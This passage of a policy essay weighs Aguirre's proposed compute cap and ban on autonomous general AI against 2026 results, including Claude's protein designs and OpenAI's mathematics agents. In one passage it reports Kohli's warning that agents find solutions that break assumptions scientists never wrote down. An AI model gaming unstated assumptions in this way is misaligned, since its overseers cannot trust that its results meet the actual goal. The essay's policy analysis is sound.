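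Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, and 354 of its 1,320 designs (about 27%) worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%. On RBX1, a target from a public competition, 40% of one Claude model's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the entrants' designs. These comparisons somewhat overstate Claude's advantage, because the competition figure averages all entrants and Anthropic's targets were mostly well-studied. For one protein, none of Claude's 90 designs were confirmed to bind.

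In this experiment Claude took over the work of the specialist who spends days or weeks running the models, but it did not replace the models themselves. Anthropic allowed up to 12,500 processor-hours for running them in a single session. It has since built the same arrangement into its research software, Claude Science, which according to DIGIT connects to Evo 2, OpenFold3 and Boltz-2, among others.

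However, general models have begun to replace some narrow software. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude raw files from two instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and measure its purity. Without the manufacturer's programs, Claude worked out an undocumented file format and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. A language model can interpret a file by writing ordinary code. A dedicated model is likely to remain useful for longer in predicting a protein's shape, because that requires patterns learned from a vast number of sequences and structures.

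### What Aguirre's rules would have blocked

The companies have not published how much computation they used to train their newest models, so applying Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations to the results of 2026 involves some guesswork.

By his estimates, the cap is about 50 times what GPT-4 used. If the largest training runs had grown slightly more than threefold a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, they would have passed the cap by September 2026. They had been growing faster than that until 2024, so OpenAI's internal model was probably over the cap.

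| Result | How the system worked | Ban on highly autonomous, general and capable systems | Cap on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours, with people redirecting them | Probably blocked | Probably blocked |
| The 372 results of October | Mostly one agent answering one prompt | Probably allowed, with careful management | Probably blocked |
| ART enzyme system | About 950 agents with high-level direction | Uncertain | Uncertain |
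| Claude's protein designs | One prompt, then a day or two of unattended work | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| IsoDDE | Predictions for chemists to act on | Allowed | Almost certainly allowed |

Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 operations per second would probably have made no difference. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on Navier–Stokes over 88 hours, or about 410,000 a second. A model needs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. If OpenAI's model used a trillion parameters for each token, writing the text took about 8 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the limit. Reading would have added to the total.

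The cap on training would therefore have been the main restriction on the results in mathematics, though it might have delayed them instead of preventing them. Suppose the September model needed ten times as much computing as the cap allowed. If better methods cut the computing required 2.5-fold each year, the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, a developer could train an equally good model under the cap in about two and a half years. Lowering the cap in the meantime would lengthen the wait.

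### The price of a short lead

Advocates of tool AI can answer that people could get much of this from general systems under close human control. The October results are their best example. A mathematician chooses a problem, the system works for a few hours and returns a proof, and Lean checks it. Nobody has to trust the system's motives, and it doesn't need to send an email or spend any money. Aguirre's scheme allows a very capable system of this kind, so he would object to the October model's size.

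People would still need to check the results. Kohli warns that agents tend to find solutions that break assumptions the scientists never wrote down. Lean poses a similar problem because a Lean proof establishes only the statement someone gives it. A few days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Close supervision gives people the chance to catch such errors, but it slows the work.

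A second possibility is a narrow prover, developed from AlphaProof and trained only on mathematics. It would not need training in biology, persuasion or computer security. But AlphaProof contained a language model and needed Gemini to prepare its problems, and no comparably narrow system has matched the general models' record in 2026. Unless that changes, a strict tool-only regime would give up a good deal of mathematics.

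Those losses might be tolerable for a while. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he is certain some of the ideas will eventually have one (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't affect how engineers use the equations for aircraft or weather forecasts (Plus Magazine). Few people would have been harmed if these theorems had come ten years later.

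Barnett accepts that safety can justify some delay. He would clearly take a one-year delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. He opposes slowing down because he thinks the danger is very low and delay would barely reduce it. He also says that general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without making them less useful. Aguirre could agree and still point out that danger and usefulness need not fall at the same rate. A mathematician who only wants a proof loses very little if the agent can't act freely.

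Tight limits on general AI agents could do much more harm in medicine, where a useful agent might have to order materials, run equipment and manage a trial. So far, general systems have their strongest record in mathematics, where waiting does the least harm. In biology, they still depend on specialised models that a tool-only regime would allow. Anthropic is now extending its protein work so that Claude can run the whole process of developing a drug. If that succeeds, tight limits on such agents will make some patients wait longer for treatment.
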